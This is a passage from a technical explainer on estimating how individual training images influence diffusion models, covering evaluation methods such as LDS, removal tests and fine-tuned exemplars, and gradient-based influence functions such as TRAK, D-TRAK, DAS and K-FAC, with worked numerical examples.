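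NDA beats TRAK and comes fairly close to D-TRAK, both of which use the model's gradients, but all the scores are low. Zhao and colleagues also ran a removal test like the one for DAS, deleting the 1,000 top-ranked images for each of 60 pictures. On cars and horses, the median pixel distance was 8.43 for NDA, 7.68 for D-TRAK and 6.68 for a ranking by CLIP similarity. On faces, the distances were 14.38, 13.18 and 10.30 respectively.

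A training point can have a large weight but little influence on the prediction. If we add a third training point, 0.5, to the two-point example, it gets the largest weight because it lies exactly at the noisy input. Its weight is 0.453, compared with 0.400 for +1. But removing it moves the prediction by only 0.017, because the weighted average of the other two points is 0.462. Removing +1 moves the prediction by 0.347. NDA's scores leave out the factor $(D - x_i)/(1-w_i)$, so they can rank a typical image above one whose removal would change the prediction much more.

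NDA also depends partly on trained models, because Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes that gave the best linear datamodeling scores on a separate set of pictures, and computing those scores required retrained models. Once those settings are fixed, NDA gives the same scores for every model trained on the same images, even if the models learned different things from them. Zhao and colleagues found that its rankings held up across different networks and training methods.

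## How influence estimates are tested

An attribution method scores every training image, usually without training any new models. But influence is a difference between trained models, so checking the scores requires some retraining. Theory can't replace this check. For example, in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) created D-TRAK by changing an attribution formula in ways they could not justify theoretically, and the new formula predicted the behavior of retrained models more accurately.

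A check that needs much less computation is to see whether a generated picture looks like its top-ranked training images. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) calls this a common heuristic and warns that it is not always reliable. For example, suppose two models generate the same picture, but only one of them trained on the photographs that most resemble it. A search by CLIP similarity returns those photographs for both models. They look equally convincing for both, although they can't have influenced the model that never trained on them. The check can also reject correct results, possibly including the tigers that Concept-TRAK ranked highly for a picture of a jaguar.

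### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test is the LDS, which comes from *TRAK* (2023), the paper that introduced the method of that name. For one generated picture, it works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training set, usually with half the images in each.
2. Train several models from scratch on each subset, using different training seeds.
3. Compute the measurement, usually the loss on the picture, for every model, and average it over the seeds.
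4. Predict each subset's result by adding up the attribution scores of the images in it.
5. Rank the subsets by predicted result and by actual result, and correlate the two rankings.

If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $i$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

For example, suppose five subsets have predicted ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and actual ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so the score is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

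With so few subsets, random predictions would score at least 0.8 about once in 15 tries. Researchers therefore use more subsets and average the score over many pictures. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 64 subsets and 500 generated pictures. For CIFAR-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets and tested 200 pictures. The same models are used for every picture and every attribution method, so comparing another method requires no further retraining.

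Using few subsets also tends to make the average score too low. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, remove this bias with a classical correction:

$$\frac{(M+1)\,\rho - 3\tau}{M-2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of pairs of subsets that the method orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. In the example, $\tau$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and the corrected score is exactly 1, although the ranking contains two mistakes. The correction is right on average but not for every picture. For an image classifier tested on 2,000 pictures, the corrected score with 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score with 96.

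LDS compares only ranks, so an error that affects all subsets equally doesn't change it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such an error in influence functions. When they retrained without half of the data, the loss on a generated picture nearly always rose, but the estimates predicted falls about as often as rises and exaggerated the size of the changes. A method can therefore get a respectable LDS even if it wrongly predicts whether removing data will raise or lower the loss.

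The test also assumes that the scores of individual images can be added together to predict the effect of a whole set. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) avoid LDS in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* because this assumption fails for their own method and for similarity searches. The sum of 25,000 CLIP similarities, for example, doesn't predict anything in particular. A similarity search may therefore get a low LDS even if it ranks the images well.

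Published scores can also be better than those a user would get. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that TRAK and D-TRAK often fail unless someone tunes a numerical setting called damping. Finding the best value requires retraining hundreds of models for an LDS benchmark, which is impractical for most models in use.

### The ceiling set by training randomness

Even perfect predictions would not score 100%, because the actual results contain noise from the training seeds. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between models trained on the same subset, divided by the variance between the subsets' true averages. With $R$ models per subset, Vary and colleagues show that

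$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{correlation without training noise}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

This holds exactly for ordinary correlations and approximately for rank correlations. The measured $\lambda$ was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.39 and 0.19 for two language models. For the classifier, a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For the less noisy language model, it would score 0.92 with one and 0.98 with five. An LDS of 0.45 could therefore be nearly perfect in one experiment and mediocre in another.

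Those ratios may not carry over to diffusion models, but training seeds matter there too. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), retraining an image generator with a new seed changed its Fréchet inception distance 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same model. The training data stayed the same, so $\lambda$ can't be estimated from this result.

To estimate the ceiling, Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrain a single model on each subset and use its results as predictions, as if retraining were one more attribution method. It looks like the best any method could do, since it carries out the removal that the others only approximate. But the retrained model has training noise of its own, so its expected score is

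$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/R)}}$$

With the classifier's $\lambda$, a single retrained model per subset scores 0.37 against the average of five others, less than half of the true ceiling of 0.77. A method that predicts the average over seeds well could therefore score higher than actual retraining. The single model's score is still useful because we can use it to work out $\lambda$ and then compute the ceiling. With one model per subset on each side, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between the two sides.

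Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from the spread between seeds and subtract it. For instance, suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 10 across subsets, and models trained on the same subset with different seeds have a variance of 6. Noise then accounts for $6/2 = 3$ of the 10, and subtracting it raises an observed correlation of 0.50 to $0.50\sqrt{10/7} \approx 0.60$. In their experiments, two seeds per subset reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

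### Removing the top-ranked images

Removal tests, such as the one used for DAS, are closer to what most people mean by influence. They check whether a model still produces a picture after retraining without the training images ranked most influential for it.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues tested influence estimates on a latent diffusion model trained on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. They generated 110 pictures. For each one, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images ranked as most influential (0.4% to 3.4% of the data) and trained a new model on the rest. Testing one method took 330 training runs, one for each combination of picture and number of images removed.

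They also removed images at random, and images that resembled the generated picture according to CLIP or DINO. DINO is another network that computes image embeddings. The table gives the average rise in the loss on the generated picture, in thousandths.

| Images removed | Random | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 4,000 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 8.1 |

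Removing images at random shows how much of the change comes from retraining alone. The loss rose by 3.5 whether 500 or 4,000 random images were removed, so the missing images hardly mattered. Presumably a model fits its own output better than any newly trained model does. Without this baseline, someone could attribute a rise of 4.2 to the missing images, when most of it would come from retraining.

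Comparing a method with similarity-based removal tests whether it gains anything from using the generator. With 4,000 images removed, DINO, an ordinary image search, did better than most of the gradient-based methods. The best method reached 9.8, and DINO achieved almost three quarters of that effect, measured from the random baseline. Similarity is therefore often a decent guide to which images matter as a group, but it can't establish that they mattered.

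A newer version of the test needs far fewer models. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) take 20 generated pictures, remove the 2% of training images ranked most influential for each, up to 40% of the data in total, and retrain once. They repeat this six times with different seeds, which gives 120 pictures per method. The test works because pictures generated from the same noise seed stay very similar when a random 40% of the training data is removed.

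The score is the probability that a picture changes more after targeted removal than another picture does after random removal, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A CLIP search averaged 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on MSCOCO. Removing training images for 20 pictures at once saves compute, but a picture may then change because of images removed for one of the other 19. Random removal controls for the amount of missing data but not for this effect.

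If the model still generates the picture without the 500 images, the method may have chosen the wrong images, or there may be no set of 500 whose removal would change the picture. The test can't distinguish these explanations unless another method finds a set that works. Even when the picture does change, it is hard to tell how much each image mattered. Perhaps removing 50 of the 500 caused the whole change, or perhaps any 100 of them would have been enough to preserve the picture. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues acknowledge that images may interact in ways that individual scores don't capture. With the two clock photographs, a method that ranks both copies at the top passes the test, even if removing either one alone would change nothing.

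### From large groups to one image

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use both tests on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Their removal tests take out 1,000 or 5,000 images (2% or 10%) and cover only five generated pictures. Their LDS test takes out 25,000 images at a time. Good results in such tests are evidence that the estimates work for groups of those sizes.

LDS barely changes when a method misjudges a single image. Suppose a training set has 5,000 images with equally large influences, half positive and half negative, that add up exactly. If a method scores one image as zero and all the others correctly, its correlation drops from 1 to 0.9999. The photographer who took that image would have good reason to complain, but no realistic number of retrained models would reveal the error.

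The size of the subsets may matter less when both are large. *TRAK* reports that, for a classifier, scores on random halves of the data correlate strongly with scores on random three-quarters. But leaving out a quarter of a training set is very different from leaving out one image. Similarly, Lin and colleagues got a good LDS over random halves of 258 artists, but this doesn't validate the score of any one artist.

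Testing a claim about one photograph's influence requires training many models with it and many without it, sometimes hundreds of each. For a claim about an artist's influence, a fair test would compare the effect of removing the artist's works with the effect of removing the same number of works by others.

### Adding known images

Most researchers could not repeatedly retrain a model as large as Stable Diffusion. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) instead added images whose influence they could be sure of. They fine-tuned the pretrained model (trained it further) on an exemplar, which was either one photograph of an object or a small collection of images in one artistic style. The fine-tuning took about six minutes and tied the exemplar to a new word. They then used prompts containing that word to generate pictures, such as the object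 in a new setting or a new subject in the style.

They made more than 18,000 fine-tuned models and over four million pictures this way. To test a method, they hid the exemplars among a million random images from LAION, the source of the model's original training data, and measured the share of exemplars the method ranked in its top ten. Random ranking would place about 0.001% of them there. Existing image embeddings found between 19% and 55% of the exemplars for objects and between 17% and 23% for styles. Embeddings designed for detecting copies did poorly, probably because the generated pictures often differed a lot from the exemplar. Training an extra layer on the benchmark improved the results, including for kinds of objects and collections of art that the training had not covered.

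Later researchers used the test to check influence estimates for large models. In 2024, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues took 20 of the fine-tuned models, generated 20 pictures from each, and searched for the exemplars among 100,000 LAION images. They called it the only tractable test for large text-to-image models at the time, but warned that it has limited bearing on larger training sets. Concept-TRAK's test with newly taught words works the same way.

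The test counts every pretraining image as a wrong answer, even though these images also influenced the generated pictures, since the model needed them to draw anything at all. It also favours methods that measure resemblance. Wang, Efros and colleagues dropped categories of objects for which the fine-tuned model did not reproduce the exemplar faithfully, so in the remaining cases the exemplar usually resembles the pictures it influenced.

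Fine-tuning on a few images may also work differently from pretraining, where each image is one of millions or billions and has no dedicated word. Wang, Efros and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs. Embeddings that did well on the main test generally did well on the smaller sets too, but the correlation was weaker with 1,000 photographs.

The removal test on MSCOCO allows a more direct comparison because it included the embeddings that had extra training on the addition test. Removing 4,000 images chosen using DINO raised the loss by 0.0081, both with and without that training. For CLIP, the loss rose by 0.0064 without the training and 0.0069 with it. The training made both embeddings better at finding fine-tuning exemplars, but did little to help them find the images that mattered to a model trained from scratch.

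## Estimating influence from gradients

An attribution method based on gradients can score every training image without retraining the model, although testing such a method takes hundreds of retrained models. It computes how the trained parameters would change if one example had slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates to removing the example. Statisticians developed this calculation, called the influence function, to study how single observations affect an estimate. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) trace its revival in deep learning to Koh and Liang (2017).

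### Deriving the influence function

Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. Now reduce the weight of one example $x_j$ by $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, x_j)$, and write $\theta(\varepsilon)$ for the new minimum. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(\varepsilon)\big) - \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell\big(\theta(\varepsilon), x_j\big) = 0$$

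This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so we can differentiate it. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the first term changes at the rate $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. The second term changes at the rate $-\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j)$. The two rates must cancel, which gives

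$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j)$$

Removing the example means $\varepsilon = 1/N$, so the predicted shift in the parameters is this rate divided by $N$. To predict the change in a measurement $m$, we multiply the shift by the gradient of $m$:

$$m\big(\theta(D \setminus x_j)\big) - m\big(\theta(D)\big) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j)$$

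The example's gradient points in the direction that increases its own loss, and removing the example lets the parameters move that way. The inverse Hessian scales this movement, making it larger where the training loss is flat and smaller where it curves steeply. The gradient of $m$ converts the movement into a change in $m$, the quantity of interest. For a group of images, we add their scores.

Suppose a model estimates the mean of the numbers 0, 0 and 3 by minimising the average of $(\theta - x)^2$. The minimum is at $\theta = 1$, and the second derivative is 2 everywhere. The gradient for the 3 is $2(1 - 3) = -4$. Dividing by 2 and then by $N = 3$ gives the predicted shift from removing the 3, which is −0.667, from 1 to 0.333. The true mean of the remaining numbers is 0. The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full set, and removing the 3 also removes a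 third of that curvature. With 3,000 numbers instead of three, the error would be one part in 3,000 of the true shift.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian is invertible. Neural networks meet none of these conditions. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so there is no single best $\theta$. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out. The Hessian can then have directions with no curvature, where the predicted shift is infinite, or with negative curvature, where dividing by it reverses the sign of the prediction.

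Stopping short of the minimum saves compute, and it also helps a diffusion model generate new images. A network with enough parameters that fully minimised its training loss would approach the ideal denoiser, which can only copy training images. The formula's derivation assumes a model at the minimum, so experiments are needed to test whether the formula still works for a model that generates new images.

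### Making the curvature manageable

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a network with 38.3 million parameters, whose Hessian has about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries and would take nearly six million gigabytes to store. Leaving out the Hessian and taking the product of the two gradients directly works badly. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on the 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, this product had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 4.0% for generated pictures, lower than the 5.4% from comparing raw pixels. TRAK, which includes an estimate of the curvature, reached 15.9%.

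Most methods start by replacing the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix. Suppose a network has one parameter and one output $f(\theta)$, and the loss is $(e - f(\theta))^2$. The second derivative is

$$2 f'(\theta)^2 - 2\,\big(e - f(\theta)\big) f''(\theta)$$

The Gauss-Newton approximation drops the second term of the Hessian, treating the network's output as linear in its parameters near their current values. The remaining term has no negative curvature, so negative curvature can't give a prediction the wrong sign.

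Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that there are two versions of this matrix for diffusion models. The first treats the denoiser's output as linear in the parameters, as above. The second treats the exponential of minus the loss as linear, which is harder to justify. It gives the average, over training images, of each loss gradient multiplied by itself:

$$C_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \nabla\ell(\theta, x_n)\,\nabla\ell(\theta, x_n)^\top$$

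For the numbers 0, 0 and 3, the first version gives the exact curvature, 2. The second averages the squares of the gradients 2, 2 and −4, which gives 8, so the predicted shift from removing the 3 shrinks to −0.167. If we divide all the data by ten, the true curvature is still 2, but the second version gives 0.08 and predicts that removing the 0.3 will move the mean from 0.1 to −1.57. This happens because the second version measures how large the errors are rather than how sharply the loss curves. With a single parameter, this changes only the scale of the scores, but with millions it stretches some directions more than others and can change the ranking.

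Either matrix is as large as the Hessian itself. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, shrinks it by treating each layer of the network separately and assuming that the layers don't interact. Within a layer, write $a$ for the list of inputs and $b$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights consists of every entry of $b$ multiplied by every entry of $a$. K-FAC then replaces an average of products with a product of averages:

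$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes bb^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[bb^\top\big]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and its block of the full matrix has almost 69 billion entries. K-FAC stores two 512-by-512 matrices instead, and inverting them is enough to invert the whole block. This approximation introduces some error. If the two quantities being multiplied are 1 and 3 for one image and 3 and 1 for another, the true average product is 3, but the product of the averages is 4. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but re-measures the curvature along each one, which improved the scores in every version that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried. For their network, the inverse takes up 1.57 gigabytes.

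TRAK and related methods use random projection, multiplying each gradient by a random matrix to reduce its 38 million numbers to 32,768 mixtures. The dot product of two projected gradients stays close to that of the originals, and the curvature matrix shrinks to 4.3 gigabytes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that using fewer mixtures gave worse results. They note that nobody has established how many a larger network would need.

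A third option, LiSSA, avoids storing a matrix. This algorithm, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe, approximates the product of the inverse curvature and a gradient through repeated small corrections. It often needs thousands of corrections for each picture, and each one takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC is more accurate for large models, but their argument assumes that EK-FAC has already found the right directions, which is much of what is in question.

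All of these methods use damping, which means adding a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. Suppose the curvature is 2 in one direction and 0.0001 in another, and the gradient is 1 in both. Without damping, the predicted movements are 0.5 and 10,000, so the second direction dominates the estimate. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are about 0.5 and 99. A very large $\lambda$ makes the curvature irrelevant, and the estimate reduces to the plain product of gradients, up to a constant factor.

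Damping matters most for $C_{\text{loss}}$. With 5,000 training images, this matrix is a sum of 5,000 rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most 5,000. Even after projection to 32,768 dimensions, it has no curvature in most directions.

### Four methods in one formula

Mlodozeniec and colleagues fit earlier methods into the same scheme as their own. Each computes a score of the form

$$u(x)^\top \,(C + \lambda I)^{-1}\, v(x_j)$$

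where $u$ is a gradient for the generated picture $x$, $v$ is a gradient for the training image $x_j$, and $C$ is the curvature matrix. DAS fits the formula too, with two extra steps.

| Method | Function behind $u$ and $v$ | Curvature $C$ | Size reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Loss | Products of loss gradients | Random projection |
| D-TRAK | Squared size of the predicted noise | Products of the same function's gradients | Random projection |
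| DAS | Predicted noise, with $v$ multiplied by the prediction error | Products of the prediction's gradients | Random projection |
| K-FAC influence | Loss or ELBO for $u$, loss for $v$ | Gauss-Newton, with the denoiser's output treated as linear | Kronecker factors |

Georgiev and co-authors adapted TRAK, a method for image classifiers, to diffusion models in *The Journey, Not the Destination*. They scored the noisy intermediate images produced while generating a picture, so their $u$ depends on the denoising step. When Zheng and colleagues used this version to score finished pictures, which it was not designed to do, it did worse than applying TRAK to the pictures directly.

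DAS starts from the argument that the distance between two models' predictions is a better measurement than the difference in their losses. To estimate that distance, Lin, Tao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Treat the predicted noise as a linear function of the parameters.
2. Estimate the parameters after removal with one Newton step, a jump to the minimum of the parabola that best fits the loss on the remaining data.
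3. Multiply the shift in parameters by the gradient of the prediction, and square the result.

The Newton step uses the curvature computed without the removed image, so its influence formula is divided by 1 minus the image's leverage. Leverage measures how strongly an image determines the model's fit to that same image. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives the full TRAK formula, which has the same denominator. The denominator was left out of TRAK because it made little difference to the results.

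DAS therefore differs from TRAK in several ways at once. It computes its curvature matrix from gradients of the prediction, as the better-motivated Gauss-Newton version does, so a higher score for DAS could result as much from the curvature matrix as from the choice of measurement.

These calculations take less compute than retraining, but still a lot. For CIFAR-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor to compute the K-FAC curvature and almost six more for the gradients of the 50,000 training images, each averaged over 250 random draws of noise. The gradients for 200 generated pictures added about a minute. TRAK took about 15 hours in total. For large training sets, Lin, Tao and colleagues suggest using CLIP to find the 1,000 training images most similar to the generated picture and scoring only those. This leaves out any image that influenced the picture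 without resembling it.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

The table shows the LDS that Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured for the loss on generated pictures. The first number is for the best damping value found by trial, and the number in brackets is for the default value.

| Method | Cars and horses | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 5.3% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
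| TRAK | 10.3% (1.3%) | 8.9% (5.2%) | 9.8% (7.5%) |
| D-TRAK | 20.9% (0.1%) | 15.4% (0.9%) | 13.8% (1.0%) |
| K-FAC influence | 26.7% (26.2%) | 22.6% (20.4%) | 16.9% (16.0%) |
| One retrained model | 50.3% | 41.2% | 21.3% |

K-FAC influence has the highest score of the estimates on all three datasets. Its lead is much larger in practice than when the damping is tuned, because few users could tune it. D-TRAK does no better than guessing with its default damping, whereas K-FAC influence worked about equally well with any sufficiently small damping value.

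On the artworks, K-FAC influence scores 16.9% and a single retrained model scores 21.3%, both well below what a perfect prediction would score. Judging by the retrained models' results, that maximum is roughly 85% for cars and horses, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 63% for the artworks. K-FAC influence reaches 27% to 31% of the maximum on each set, so the artworks are harder to predict mainly because retraining on them is more random.

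In the removal test, the same researchers retrained the model without the top-ranked 2% or 10% of training images. The table shows how much the loss on the generated picture rose, in ten-thousandths.

| Images removed | Random | TRAK | D-TRAK | K-FAC influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and horses, 2% | 19 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Cars and horses, 10% | 22 | 31 | 37 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 2.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
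| CIFAR-10, 10% | 3.1 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

D-TRAK beat K-FAC influence in one of the four comparisons and tied with it in another, although Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that K-FAC influence consistently picks more influential images than the other methods. With five pictures per comparison, the standard errors are 5 to 6 units for cars and horses and 3 to 5 for CIFAR-10, too large to tell which of the two methods is better. Both find images that are more influential than random ones.

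Lin, Tao and colleagues report that DAS scored higher than TRAK and D-TRAK on every dataset they tested. This comparison used generated images, with gradients computed at 100 noise levels.

| Training set | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and horses | 15.9% | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
| Artworks in two styles | 20.0% | 26.5% | 32.3% |
| Artworks in five styles | 19.5% | 23.9% | 32.8% |

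With only ten noise levels, DAS still scored 30.8% and 31.7% on the two sets of artworks, while TRAK fell below 9% on both.

The scores of 30.7% for DAS and 26.7% for K-FAC influence don't show that DAS is better, because the two groups trained different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained theirs for about four times as many passes through the cars and horses, because the recipe Zheng and colleagues had used left the models visibly undertrained. Both groups also tested D-TRAK, which allows a rough comparison. On cars and horses, DAS scored 1.2 times as high as D-TRAK, and K-FAC influence scored 1.3 times as high. On CIFAR-10, both scored about 1.5 times as high. To find out which is better, someone would have to run both on the same retrained models.

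### The wrong loss gives better predictions

Zheng and colleagues found D-TRAK by chance while trying to apply TRAK to diffusion models. Gradients of two other quantities scored higher than the gradient of the training loss, even though their tests measured changes in that loss. On images of cars and horses, the gradient of the training loss scored 15.5%, while that of the squared size of the predicted noise scored 23.9%. The gradient of the average predicted noise value scored 21.5%, although that average is of no interest in itself.

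They then tried a range of mixtures. Up to a constant, each gradient has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,e}\Big[\big(\eta\,\epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\,e\big)^\top \nabla_\theta\,\epsilon_\theta\Big]$$

where $\eta = 1$ uses only the predicted noise, $\eta = 0$ uses only the true noise, and $\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives the correct loss. The correct loss had the lowest score of all, and scores rose steadily towards both ends.

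All these gradients contain the derivatives of the prediction, $\nabla_\theta\,\epsilon_\theta$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the function being differentiated. For the correct loss, that factor is the prediction error, which is small and mostly unpredictable in a well-trained model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the other functions preserve more of the information in the derivatives. Consistent with this, they found that TRAK often did better with parameters saved partway through training, when the errors were presumably larger, while D-TRAK did best with the finished model.

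Lin, Tao and colleagues attribute D-TRAK's success to its leaving the true noise out of the comparison. This doesn't explain why D-TRAK predicts the loss better than the loss's own gradient does. It could be a reason to measure something other than the loss, but the tests measured the loss.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK's odd function may partly repair a poor curvature matrix. In TRAK and D-TRAK, changing the function also changes $C$, because $C$ is built from the same gradients. The first Gauss-Newton version doesn't contain the true noise, so replacing the noise with zero wouldn't change it. In support of this explanation, K-FAC influence beats D-TRAK on LDS while using the correct loss. They also tried using the squared size of the prediction in K-FAC influence for the generated picture only, keeping the curvature and the training gradients correct. The resulting estimates'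 correlation with changes in the loss at ten noise levels lay between −13% and 3%. The squared size is clearly no better as a measurement, and it helps only when it replaces the loss everywhere.

### Noisier steps stand in for cleaner ones

K-FAC influence also has an anomaly, in that the gradient of the plain loss predicts changes in the ELBO better than the ELBO's own gradient does. On cars and horses, the loss's gradient gave an LDS of 27.1% and the ELBO's gave 13.6%. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 15.4% and 10.4%. The loss's gradient also better predicted changes in the log-probability on cars and horses, scoring 21.6% compared with 10.1% for the ELBO's.

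The ELBO puts most of its weight on the cleanest steps, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked at noise levels individually. The table shows how well different quantities predicted the change in the loss at step 50 of 1,000, where the image is still almost clean.

| Loss used to predict the change at step 50 | Influence estimate | One retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 12.0% | 36.3% |
| Step 100 | 17.4% | 33.1% |
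| Step 200 | 18.5% | 26.2% |
| Step 500 | 16.0% | 13.4% |

The loss at step 50 in one retrained model best predicts the loss at step 50 in other models trained on the same half of the data. The influence estimate, however, predicts that loss better when it is computed at a different step. The changes at clean steps are repeatable, but the formula fails to capture them. A score based on the plain loss avoids part of this failure by giving less weight to the steps where the estimates are worst.

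Liu and colleagues more directly address the risk that one part of the noise schedule dominates the influence estimate. They put the influence at each noise level on a common scale before combining the levels, and they leave out the usual weights.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested a smaller change by halving the weight of random examples instead of deleting them, and the predictions got worse. The correlation between the estimated and actual change was −2.4% at step 50 and −33.5% at step 500, which is fairly strong but in the wrong direction. The predictions should have improved if the only problem were that removing half of the data is too large a change for a linear estimate. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from training randomness, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one retrained model still predicted the others with a correlation of 23.4%.

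This is the most troubling anomaly, since a first-order estimate should be most accurate for small changes. It suggests that the estimated rate of change is wrong at clean steps, whether because the curvature is approximate or because the model was never at a minimum. If so, a better extrapolation would not fix the estimate.

### Predicted falls and actual rises

Influence functions predict a fall in the loss about half of the time, but the loss rarely falls. For cars and horses, the losses at steps 1, 50 and 100 rose in every case that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested.

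A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model of the mean, trained on 0, 0 and 3, has "generated" the number 1.1, close to its own $\theta$ of 1. The loss on 1.1 is $(1 - 1.1)^2 = 0.01$. Removing one of the zeros should move $\theta$ up towards 1.1, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.067, to below zero, which is impossible for a squared error. In fact $\theta$ moves past 1.1 to 1.5, and the loss rises to 0.16. Removing the 3 instead also raises the loss. A model fits its own output unusually well, so almost any change to the parameters makes the fit worse, and a linear formula can't represent a quantity that rises in both directions.

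If this is what happens in diffusion models, retraining on the full training set with a new training seed should also raise the loss. Shorter training may also explain part of the rise, since the CIFAR-10 models trained on half of the data were trained for 80,000 steps and the original for 160,000.

Under both explanations, the loss would rise by a similar amount whichever half of the training data is removed, so the LDS wouldn't change. This would also help explain why DAS does well even though its scores are squares and can't be negative. Leaving this amount out of the scores may not matter to a developer who wants to know which images to examine first. But it matters a great deal if a scheme reduces an owner's payment when a score is negative, because many of the negative scores would be artefacts of the formula.

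The predicted changes in loss are also much too large. For CIFAR-10, they spread over several tenths, while the actual changes stayed within a few thousandths.

### Corrections, and what the scores can still mean

For simpler models, the usual complaint is the opposite, that influence functions predict changes that are too small. To correct this, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes computing a separate Newton step for leaving out each example and adding up the steps. In many standard statistical models, this amounts to multiplying the influence function by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. For the mean of 0, 0 and 3, each number has a leverage of one third, so the factor is 1.5. The predicted shift from removing the 3 becomes −1, which is exactly right.

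They tested the correction with logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on five image, text and sound datasets, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled ones almost always matched them closely. The difference in accuracy was largest when the model had about as many parameters as examples or more, as most diffusion models do.

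The correction is less promising for diffusion models than this suggests. The factor is never less than 1, so it enlarges estimates that are already far too large and can't turn a predicted fall into a rise. It could still improve a ranking if leverage varied widely between images, but neither TRAK's creators nor Liu and colleagues found that it made much difference. Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof also requires a convex loss, and they ran no tests on neural networks trained end to end.

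Adding up separate steps is also inaccurate when the removed examples resemble each other. Removing both zeros from the set moves the mean from 1 to 3, but the ordinary influence function predicts 1.67 and the rescaled version predicts 2, because each zero's step is calculated with the other zero still in the set. The proof rules out this problem with the assumption that different examples mostly affect different directions in the parameter space. That is plausible for random photographs but much less so for fifty paintings by one artist, and royalties and lawsuits usually concern groups of the second kind. A single Newton step for the whole group would avoid the problem, and for the mean it gives exactly 3, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group.

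Another response is to change what the score is supposed to predict. Zhu and Cangelosi describe research showing that influence functions can disagree with retraining in neural networks and still agree with a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. This is how the trained model would adjust to a change in one example's weight if a penalty kept it close to its present predictions and parameters. It applies to the existing model and involves no new training seed. This may be useful to a developer trying to understand a finished model, but it doesn't tell an artist what the model would have generated if it had been trained without her work.

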